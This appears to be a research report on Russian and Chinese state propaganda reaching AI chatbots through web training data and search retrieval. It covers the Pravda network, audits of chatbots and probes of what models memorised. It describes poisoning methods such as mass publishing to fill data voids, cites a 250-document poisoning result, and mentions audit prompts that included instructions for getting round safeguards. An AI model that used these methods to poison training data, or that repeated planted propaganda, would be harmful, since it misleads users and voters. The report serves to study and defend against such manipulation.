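*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes a smaller test that the three fact-checkers ran for the news outlet CivilNet. The test covered seven false stories from Storm-1516 and other campaigns before Armenia's June 2026 election. One story began in March with doctored videos in which the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth seemed to criticise the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan.

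Months after CivilNet had debunked the videos, its team asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally known artists had criticised Pashinyan. They asked each model twice in each of three languages, and 11 of the 24 answers were a confident yes. The question was neutral, so leading wording does not explain these answers.

For the other six stories, the chatbots gave only one wrong answer in 144 to neutral questions. Loaded questions did not raise the error rate, perhaps because an openly false premise makes a model answer more cautiously. But when the team told the chatbots to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for one of the stories, 53.3 percent of the answers were propaganda. That figure measures how often the chatbots followed the user's instructions and has little to do with planted text.

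It isn't clear that the videos caused the 11 wrong answers. Months had passed, so the claim could have come from newer training data or a search. The question was also so broad that a model might have answered yes without any exposure to the story. Claude named Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, and Gemini named an Armenian musician and an actress. Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no such criticism by any of them. An answer naming Mustaine or Filth would be much better evidence, because a model is unlikely to connect either man with Armenian politics by chance.

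## The Pravda network and the public web archive

The Pravda network's automated websites copy Russian state news and posts from pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram, and republish them in many languages. Unlike Storm-1516, whose operators invent a few stories and work hard to get people to notice them, the network publishes millions of copied articles that hardly anyone reads. *Pravda* is Russian for "truth", and the sites have no connection with the Communist Party newspaper that printed the AIDS cartoon.

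### How the network grew

The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites in three groups. The oldest 147 date from 2013 onwards, are named after Russian and Ukrainian places, and mostly carry harmless local news. Another 41 appeared in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and target Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. The last five launched in the summer of 2023 and target readers in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking countries.

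VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web design firm in Simferopol, Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, has been building news sites since 2013, and old copies of some of them have the firm's logo at the foot of the page. According to the second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), the firm created 30 sites within a few minutes on 29 November 2018.

EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reports that the network expanded within weeks of VIGINUM exposing it. A year later the American Sunlight Project counted 97 sites on 182 web addresses, with targets including Cameroon, South Korea, NATO and Emmanuel Macron. Other counts differ because researchers include different parts of the network. NewsGuard's was 150, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025,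 but DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) shows that the sites were still active in March 2026.

### What the sites publish

Software copies text from Russian news agencies, Telegram channels and the official pages of local institutions, translates it and posts it on the sites around the clock. The sites do no reporting of their own. The translations can be poor. One French article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "the Column", because the software had translated her surname. The operators mainly choose which sources each site copies.

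DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, had collected more than 3.7 million of the network's articles by April 2025. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* lists the Russian news agency TASS as the most frequent source, with 136,000 articles, and the broadcaster RT as the fifth, with 54,000. The top five outlets account for only about 12 percent of the total. One French-language Telegram channel, supposedly run by a Russian special forces soldier, supplied 53,600 articles, almost as many as RT.

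VIGINUM found the source listed at the bottom of every article on the French site, which is unusual for information laundering. The network disguises the material mostly by publishing it under a different web address. The United States, Canada and the EU have restricted many of the outlets it copies, but an editor or filter that rejects RT's own site may still accept the same text from news-pravda.com.

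To estimate the network's yearly output, the American Sunlight Project counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours. The average was 213.4 per site, which for 97 sites comes to about 20,700 every two days, or 3.8 million a year. (The organisation's own total is slightly lower, apparently because it multiplied by 95.) More than half of the articles in the sample came from one Serbian-language site, and the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Still, the estimate fits fairly well with a later count. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, gives a total of 5.8 million articles in November 2025. If ISD and DFRLab counted the same sites, the network added about 2.1 million articles in seven months, which is close to the estimated rate.

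### Whether machines are the audience

The American Sunlight Project suspected the network of LLM grooming mainly because its operators did so little for human readers. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search box, photos overlapped the text, and the home pages often stopped scrolling. RT, by contrast, spends money on making its site pleasant to use. The organisation also noted that the Pravda sites started in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out.

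The timing is weak evidence, because TigerWeb was already registering news sites in batches in 2013. In 2023 it applied the same method to new countries, and the war adequately explains which countries it chose. The American site is also an extreme case. The five sites that VIGINUM studied averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, which is low for a news site but not negligible.

A simpler explanation is that TigerWeb, which sells search engine optimization to ordinary businesses, wanted the sites to rank highly in search results. VIGINUM found that the French site did not appear among the first Google results for "France Ukraine" but ranked first for the much narrower query "leader palestine syndicate". An operator trying to appear in rare searches like this one needs a huge number of pages, since each additional page can match a few more of them. Broken home pages also matter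 less, because visitors from Google land directly on an article.

TigerWeb may also have been producing pages to fill a client's order. VIGINUM suspects that the firm works for a client, which VIGINUM could not identify, partly because the network resembles Inforos, another group of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. A contractor paid by the page would produce many pages and neglect the readers, but nobody has published a TigerWeb contract with such terms. Another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). The agency's plans name both chatbots and search engines as targets, so they support both explanations.

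The American Sunlight Project listed two possible motives besides influencing language models: saturating the web and making claims more believable through repetition. It said that the network could have all three. Later writers have been less cautious. In 2026 DFRLab called the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. Andreyeva, in *Taming the Machines*, presents corrupting training data as the network's primary purpose. Neither cites a document or statement from the operators. The Decoder's coverage of the network quotes John Mark Dougan, who ran sites for Storm-1516, but there is no public evidence that he runs the Pravda sites.

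The operators clearly want crawlers to find their pages, but it is much less clear that in 2023 they were thinking of language models rather than Google. Their intent may make little difference to the effect on chatbots, since a page that ranks well in a search engine can reach a chatbot through retrieval.

### Citations on Wikipedia

On 22 December 2023 a user started an article on French Wikipedia about Operation Prosperity Guardian, the American-led naval mission in the Red Sea. The next day another user added two articles from pravda-fr.com as sources, both of which had come from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

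VIGINUM reported this one case, but Andreyeva calls it "systematic insertion" of links. A year later, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) described a wider search by CheckFirst, which found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together nearly four fifths of the total. English had 133 and French 28. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, a site from 2013, rather than to the newer Pravda sites.

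DFRLab thinks these links are part of a strategy because they increased after the invasion and came in bursts. But many of them support biographies, reports of regional elections and timelines of the war. Ukrainian Wikipedia cites the network in articles on Russian military losses, which Russian propagandists would probably not want to publicise. An ordinary editor who needed a source on a provincial politician and found a local news site would add the same kind of link. DFRLab did not identify the editors, so it cannot tell whether propagandists or ordinary editors added the links.

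The links also have a limited effect on language models, because developers who train on Wikipedia use the text of its articles, not the pages those articles cite. A claim from a Pravda story reaches a model through Wikipedia only if an editor has also put it into the article, and many of the claims behind these links may be true. The Atlantic Council, DFRLab's parent organisation, wrote that through Wikipedia and news outlets "Russian tropes are rewriting the story of Russia's war in Ukraine", but a count of links does not establish that.

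On X, CheckFirst found 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to misleading posts) that linked to Pravda sites. Most of these notes cited the sites to debunk a claim or point out its Russian origin.

### Links from newsrooms and blogs

ISD searched other websites for links to the Pravda network between July 2024 and July 2025 and found them on 919 sites. Its analysts then read one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. The writer treated the Pravda article as an ordinary source on 81 percent of these pages, mentioned that it was Russian on 11 percent, and explained that it belonged to an influence operation on 3 percent. On the remaining 5 percent, the link was in a marginal place, such as a reader's comment.

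*The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* were among the outlets that linked without a warning. Links from such outlets are very useful for laundering information, but they are not typical. More than three quarters of the pages came from sites that mainly publish commentary, a category that includes personal blogs. ISD classified pages by how the writer presented the source, not by whether the information was wrong. A reporter who linked to a Pravda copy of a TASS story for an accurate quotation from a minister would fall into the 81 percent.

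Search engines use links as a sign that a page is worth showing, and they generally count a link from a critic too. Researchers who link to a Pravda article to refute it may therefore help it rank higher. They can avoid this by naming the page without linking to it.

### Forty thousand pages in Common Crawl

The Pravda network's pages can enter AI training data only if crawlers save them. DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, focused on news-pravda.com, the network's main English-language site.

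That site is easy to copy. Its robots.txt file, which sets out where crawlers may go, permits them to enter, and its sitemap lists pages for them to collect. Anyone who wants to appear in Google does the same, so neither file is evidence of a plan to reach language models.

The archive held 37 articles from the site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had probably begun to rate the site as more valuable, but could not confirm this. The site's page count grew even faster. The site had published 257,800 articles by April 2025, so the archive had captured fewer than one in six.

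Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly crawl, which contains about two billion, they would make up only one page in 50,000. Russian state outlets are far better represented under their own names. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 8.26 million English pages from these outlets in FineWeb, a training corpus filtered from Common Crawl. That figure includes repeated captures of the same page, but it is still about 200 times the 40,000, and those pages had already passed FineWeb's filters.

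DFRLab nevertheless expects that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible for data voids and for languages with little text online, where a few hundred pages could be most of the relevant training data. It is a guess for the war in Ukraine as a whole, which has an enormous amount of English coverage. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but it did not test whether Pravda articles have the same effect.

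### What Llama could recite

DFRLab then probed whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, had memorized archived propaganda. The model has been pretrained but hasn't gone through the later stages that produce a chatbot. It continues whatever text it receives, which makes it easier to test for memorized passages. Each probe began with an article's opening sentence.

The results varied by source:

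| Source | In Common Crawl | Result of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| RRN, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No text reproduced |
| Glassbridge news articles | Empty pages | No text reproduced |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Archived with its text | Almost word for word |
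| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Not tested |

The audit's strongest result concerns an RT article that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks Llama had memorised the article because it was captured repeatedly. If so, 17 copies of one page affected Llama more than 10,000 different pages from RRN did.

DFRLab concludes from the RRN result that archived articles do not necessarily end up in the training data. This is right, since Meta filters its data and removes duplicates. But the failed test is weak evidence for it, because Llama may have been trained on RRN's articles without memorising them. DFRLab also does not report how many articles it tried, so readers cannot work out a success rate.

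Glassbridge, which Google described in 2024, is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media material through sites posing as independent news outlets. Their articles failed to enter the archive because the sites load the text with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves pages without running the script, so it captures only an empty frame. DFRLab checked several archived pages and found no article text in any of them.

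The same sites also carry paid press releases as plain text, and these did get into the archive. Llama reproduced one in which CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq War, timed for President Joe Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. It also reproduced company phone numbers from other releases. But DFRLab's illustration of the CGTN release comes from PR Newswire, a large commercial distributor. Llama may well have learned the text from there, in which case Glassbridge's copy made no difference.

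### Why the Pravda articles remain untested

Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and almost a year before Common Crawl began saving them in large numbers. The audit therefore provides no evidence that any model has trained on Pravda text. Llama was also about two generations behind the best models when DFRLab tested it, but companies rarely release base models of that size, so there was no obvious replacement.

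A newer model would not settle the matter on its own. Because the network copies everything, a model that recited one of its articles might have learned the text from TASS, RT or another copy. The network's translation errors would be better evidence of the source. The American Sunlight Project found that its sites often write "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, because the software follows the Russian spelling. Other automatic translations from Russian could contain the same error, so one misspelling would not be enough. But if a model reproduced a whole paragraph with several of these errors, that would be hard to explain unless it had learned the text from the network.

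Some developers remove this material before training. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. They cite DFRLab's work on the Pravda network as a reason for filtering, and they blocked web domains that regulators in the EU have banned for spreading propaganda. Plenty of pro-Kremlin text remained, so they sorted the Russian documents by subject and deleted groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents, certainly including some honest writing on those subjects. They had not tested the finished model for political bias and warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda.

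## What audits of chatbots have found, and why their figures differ

Auditors agree that chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda and link to the sites that publish it, but their figures for how often this happens range from 5 percent of answers to about 70 percent. They also disagree about the cause. Some say Russian operators have deliberately manipulated the chatbots, while others blame data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage.

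### The case for manipulation

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard's analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, using three prompts for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and a "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55 percent) repeated the claim, 82 gave no real answer and 217 debunked it.

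NewsGuard treated this as confirmation of a plan. Like the American Sunlight Project, it pointed to the network's tiny readership, and added that 56 answers linked to the network's false stories. Seven of the eight chatbots that cite sources cited at least one of those stories. When NewsGuard asked why Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. One supported its answer with three articles from a single Pravda site.

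The links are the strongest evidence in this case because they show, without any guesswork about training data, that pages from sites with almost no readers reached users of major chatbots.

The links don't show what the operators intended, and they don't explain most of the false answers. At least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no link to the network, although two of the chatbots never give sources. Other Russian operations had also spread some of the same claims. Press coverage then overstated the finding. Meduza's headline was *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, whereas NewsGuard's opening sentence refers to "retrieved data".

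### The case for data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested NewsGuard's explanation against a simpler one. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions in English, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about stories that major news outlets had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about details that only pro-Kremlin sites had reported, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia.

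Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 percent) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. None of those links appeared in answers about the widely debunked stories. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would produce links for all kinds of questions, whereas a data void would produce them only on topics that reliable outlets had not covered.

Other evidence fits their explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that search engines returned Kremlin propaganda on poorly covered subjects in the previous decade, before chatbots like these existed. In a working paper by Morgan Wack, who also studied DC Weekly, AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In its audit for June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) itself blamed the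 fact that reliable information was "often scarce or delayed".

The 416 answers in the experiment by Alyukov and colleagues are weaker evidence than they appear. Each chatbot was very consistent about whether it linked to the network, so all 34 links came from just five of the 52 possible pairings of a chatbot with a question, and four of those five involved Copilot. None of the five involved a widely debunked story, but that could easily be luck. Twelve of the 52 pairings involved such a story, and five pairings chosen at random would miss all 12 about one time in four (C(40,5)/C(52,5)).

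Pravda pages also explain few of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the Pravda network, so its errors probably came from other sites, from training or from guesswork.

The prediction about grooming is doubtful too. An operator whose pages rank poorly can expect to reach a chatbot only on subjects that few other pages cover, so a modestly successful grooming campaign would leave the same pattern as an accidental data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that this one does, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But copying everything is also an easy way to fill gaps that nobody has identified in advance.

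The two explanations are compatible, since a capable operator would aim at data voids on purpose.

### Three later audits

Later auditors asked different questions and counted different things. In *Talking points*, an investigation for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) counted how often chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in answers about the war in Ukraine. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites for disinformation risk, looked for data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), using questions built from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) at NATO StratCom COE studied what AI assistants told voters around Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026.

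| Audit | Systems | Questions and answers | Languages | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 15 Pravda claims in three wordings, 450 answers | English | False claim repeated, even with a caveat | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok | 13 questions, 416 answers | English | False claim confirmed; link to a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
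| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 15 questions about the war, 300 answers | English, Spanish, French, German, Italian | Russian state-attributed source cited | 18% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Barely covered claims, 128 answers per model | English in the published examples | Contested or false claim repeated, with or without a rebuttal | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
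| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | 54 election questions, 18,263 answers | Russian, English, Latvian | Source cited that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% (Russian), 9.8% (English), 4.0% (Latvian) |

The Pravda network rarely appears in the audits that did not start from its stories. Maristany de las Casas found two links to it. In the Latvian study, 1 percent of the citations of hostile sources were to the network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian media and institutions. Developers may have begun to filter the network out in the meantime, but the choice of questions is enough to explain much of the difference, because a question that closely matches a Pravda story is far more likely to retrieve that story than a general question about the war is.

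### Loaded questions and obscure ones

Much of NewsGuard's 33 percent comes from its malign prompts, in which a user sets out to get propaganda. Walter and Muros (2025), in *Fact check*, obtained an unpublished figure of about 16 percent for false answers to neutral or leading prompts. If that is a share of the 300 such prompts, it comes to 48 false answers, which leaves 103 for the 150 malign prompts, a rate of 69 percent. If it is a share of all 450 answers, the rates are 24 percent for neutral or leading prompts and 53 percent for malign ones.

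ISD found the same increase, with state-attributed sources appearing in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent of answers to biased ones and 24 percent of answers to "malicious" ones. One malicious prompt asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A chatbot that cites a Russian foreign ministry report in response is partly doing what the user asked.

Even a small change in a question's wording may affect an audit's results. NewsGuard asked *why* Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social. Seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had, and none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site. The new question dropped the false premise, but NewsGuard's debunking was also online by then, so the two effects are hard to separate.

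The subjects matter as much as the wording. Because Alyukov and colleagues published their links question by question, their data can show how much. Each question received 32 answers. The three widely debunked stories produced no links in 96 answers, the five NewsGuard claims produced 14 in 160 (8.75 percent), and the five obscure claims produced 20 in 160 (12.5 percent). The headline figure is the average of these rates, weighted by the number of questions of each kind:

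(3 × 0 + 5 × 8.75 + 5 × 12.5) / 13 ≈ 8.2 percent

Suppose the researchers had chosen ten widely debunked stories and three obscure claims instead. At the same rates, they would have reported:

(10 × 0 + 3 × 12.5) / 13 ≈ 2.9 percent

The figure would have been 12.5 percent with 13 obscure claims and zero with 13 debunked stories. Copilot linked to the network all eight times it was asked each of three questions, which were about $46 million stolen from Ukraine's defence ministry, biological weapons in Armenia and NATO officers in Odesa. An audit that asked only Copilot, and only those three questions, would have reported 100 percent without any change in how Copilot behaves.

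GDI's 70 percent figure estimates how often two models repeat deliberately chosen claims that hardly any reliable outlet discusses. It doesn't show how the models perform in ordinary use, and without a comparison group of well-covered claims, it can't show how much difference the data void made. GDI's 128 answers per model may also cover only 16 questions. It asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and it may have repeated the other questions as often.

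### Citing a source and repeating its claim

The Volnoye question also shows how much an audit's figures depend on scoring. According to GDI, Russia had not taken the village. Mistral's eight answers fell into four categories, from a plain yes to a statement that it had found no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. Under GDI's definition, that answer still repeats the claim, though most readers would consider it a good one.

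GDI also reports that 48 percent of Mistral's repetitions and 28 percent of Claude's presented the claim as true. That is 34 percent of all Mistral's answers (0.71 × 0.48) and 20 percent of Claude's (0.70 × 0.28). The two models repeated the claim at almost the same rate, but Mistral stated it as fact far more often.

NewsGuard's scoring was similarly strict, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim and merely urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim, which partly explains why their figure is only 5 percent. The figures also differ in whether they include non-responses. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) included them in its 24 percent failure rate on Pravda claims. The March figure of 33 percent excluded them, and would be 52 percent on the same basis as May's.

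The ISD and Latvian figures measure something different again, because an answer can cite a propaganda outlet and still be correct. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an Estonian blog's account of the Latvian study, gives the example of Claude using Russia's Central Election Commission as a source on how Latvia's electoral system works. Answers to checkable factual questions were mostly accurate, so 34.6 percent is not the share of Russian-language answers that contained propaganda.

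Citations still matter for laundering because they lend a source credibility. Among answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media, only 5.4 percent identified them as such. ISD also found an older kind of laundering. In answer to prompts in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an azerbaycan.com article accusing Ukrainian forces of war crimes, which the Azerbaijani site had copied from RT.

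Differences in scoring and timing also make rankings of chatbots unreliable. In September 2025, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked five chatbots four provocative questions in Latvian and Russian and rated Gemini the most neutral. In the Latvian study a year later, Gemini cited hostile sources more often than any other chatbot.

### The language of the question

The Latvian study offers the best evidence that language matters, because the researchers asked the same questions in each language. Russian-language answers cited hostile sources more often than Latvian ones in 52 of the 54 cases. This gap does not depend on how the researchers classified borderline outlets. The most-cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that they judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Counting only sources owned by a hostile state lowers the rates to 17.8 percent in Russian, 6.6 percent in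 English and 1.4 percent in Latvian, but it raises the Russian rate from about nine times the Latvian one to almost 13 times.

The most likely explanation is retrieval. A question in Russian tends to lead to a search in Russian, which favours pages in that language. Russian state outlets publish a lot of material in Russian, some of it aimed at Russian speakers abroad. A subject covered thoroughly in Latvian can therefore still be close to a data void in Russian.

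That would help to explain why hostile sources appeared most often in answers on well-documented subjects such as history, language policy and minority rights, which at first seems to contradict the data-void account. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, as many as 80 percent of answers cited a hostile source. Russia has promoted its own version of those subjects for decades, so the problem there is abundant propaganda more than missing information.

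A parallel study of Sweden's 2026 election, with 13,476 answers in five languages, supports this reading. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers and 0.1 percent of Swedish ones. The rates for Arabic and Somali were below 1 percent. Somali has far less text online than Russian, so a shortage of reliable pages seems to do little harm unless somebody has published hostile material in their place.

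Maristany de las Casas found that language made little difference, but none of his five languages was Russian. Citations of state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 for French and German. For the translated questions, he also connected through a country where people speak the language, so he changed both the language and the apparent location. Location can have its own effect. Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots identical English questions from Manchester and Bern, and the chatbots were less likely to cite Kremlin-controlled media when asked from Manchester. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a study of product recommendations, treats language and location as separate factors for this reason.

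Questions asked in Russian don't always lead to Russian-language sources either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together supplied 5.4 percent of the citations in answers to news questions asked in Russian, while rbc.ru, the most-cited Russian-language outlet, supplied 2.2 percent. International news gets much more English coverage than the language policy of a small country does.

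FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, offers another explanation, which is that prominent Western outlets put their articles behind paywalls while state media are free. This may lead chatbots to cite hostile sources more often in every language. But in Russian, Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5 percent of answers and Google's AI Overviews in 20 percent. Neither paywalls nor the contents of the web can explain this gap between two Google products, so it must come partly from how each one searches for and selects sources.

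Language can also affect a model's answers when it isn't searching. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models other developers had adapted from it, using ten disputed claims about Ukraine in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian users was the weakest at rejecting Russian disinformation in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users was the strongest. Training evidently affects the answers, but the language of the training material alone doesn't predict how.

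The language of a question seems to affect Western chatbots' sources more than their accuracy. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, put seven questions about the war to six chatbots and found that the four Western ones were 86 to 95 percent accurate and never endorsed propaganda outright. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin language in two of its seven Russian answers (29 percent).

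### No rise before the Latvian election

The researchers in Riga collected the assistants' answers for ten weeks before and after the vote, and exposure to hostile sources did not increase as the vote approached. They concluded that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages, and less from coordinated interference. An operation aimed at the election would have had good reason to publish more beforehand, so the lack of an increase is evidence against a successful last-minute campaign.

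The citation counts reveal less about intent, because an operator could have flooded the web with election stories that the assistants never cited. A network that publishes at full volume all year would also produce no rise in citations, because its influence would already be present in the first week. Shortly before the vote, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, perhaps because of a change to its search or filters. That drop would have lowered the average citation rate and could have masked a small rise elsewhere.

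The mix of sources is better evidence against covert grooming as the main cause. Most of the hostile citations were to institutions that publish under their own names, such as Russia's foreign ministry. These institutions wanted to influence Russian speakers in Latvia long before chatbots existed, and they still do, but chatbots could cite them even if they had no plan to reach chatbots.

### A test that could separate the explanations

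An audit that uses only obscure Pravda stories cannot separate the effect of planted text from the effect of thin coverage, because both are present for every question. A better design would vary the two independently. Auditors would search for each claim on ordinary search engines and count the reliable pages about it. Then, among claims with the same level of coverage, they would compare chatbot answers about those the network has published and those it has not.

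Auditors could invent comparison claims that are as odd as the network's and have never been published. A chatbot that accepts an invented claim is going along with the question, because no page makes that claim. If a chatbot accepted 40 percent of the network's claims and 10 percent of equally obscure invented ones, planted pages would account for roughly 30 of the 40 percentage points. If it accepted 40 percent of both, planted pages would account for none, and auditors who had not tested invented claims would have wrongly blamed the network for the chatbot's guesses.

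Auditors would also need to ask each question many times, with search on and off, and record the pages retrieved. They should test the underlying search engine separately, and *SWARM* (2026) shows how. Its programs sent neutral and propaganda-framed queries in nine languages to four search engines. They sent every query from all six of the study's locations, so that the effects of language could be separated from those of location.

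Comparing a chatbot with ordinary search results can change the verdict on it. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in English, and the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the links. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That objection is fair for the failure rate but weaker for the comparison, since the chatbots and the search engines received the same questions.

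Auditors could test whether the network's pages caused the answers by removing those pages from the search results and seeing whether the answers change. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of blocked sites, but 34 matched answers were too few to show a difference.

Evidence of the operators' purpose would have to come from what they choose to publish. Researchers could compare the Pravda network's output with everything its sources publish. If the network's software copies everything, the selection is not evidence that the operators are targeting chatbots. If it favours stories that reliable outlets have ignored, or rewrites them to match the questions people ask chatbots, someone is probably targeting data voids.

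## Chinese state-coordinated media in training data

Nobody has shown that a model learned from the Pravda network, but researchers have traced Chinese state-coordinated media through most of the path from training data to model answers. This text is largely domestic news that officials scripted for newspaper readers in China. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a training corpus for this text, tested whether commercial models could reproduce it, and measured its effect on answers about China. They ran six studies because, as they acknowledge, no single one could prove their case.

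The team studied state-coordinated media, which is news that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. The first of its two collections contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022, which some of the same researchers had previously traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Both commercial and party newspapers printed these articles, so readers could not tell from a newspaper's name who had written them. The second collection contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

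### Matching text in CulturaX

CulturaX is a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, with about 189 million Chinese documents. The team cut these documents and the state articles into overlapping runs of five words, as deduplication software does, and scored each pair by cosine similarity. If every run occurs only once in a document, the score is:

cos(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

Suppose a web page has 900 runs, a scripted article has 400, and they share 120. The score is 120/600, or 0.2, the lowest the team counted as a match. Deduplication software commonly uses a measure that gives the same pair 120/1,180, or about 0.1. A page can therefore copy 30 percent of a state article and still look like a new document to the people who build the corpus.

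The team chose a low cut-off because web pages surround an article with advertisements and other items. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6 percent involved copying, either between the two texts or from a shared source, and the other judged that 94.8 percent did, so some of the weakest matches are probably false. Most matched pages reproduced only parts of a state article.

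In all, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was 3 to 24 percent for pages that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or institutions, and roughly the overall rate for pages about football or the weather.

Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because they counted state text wherever anyone had copied it but counted Wikipedia only on its own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

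### Seven in eight matches were on other sites

Only 12.2 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. These sites were still overrepresented among the matches, since they supplied 7.64 percent of all Chinese documents in CulturaX.

The ten sites with the most matches included those of the state news agency Xinhua and China's cabinet, but also those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. The manufacturer's site had 1,571 matching pages, as many as the site of the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. The researchers do not explain why a machine manufacturer would publish party news. Somebody may have filled the site with copied text to attract visitors from search engines.

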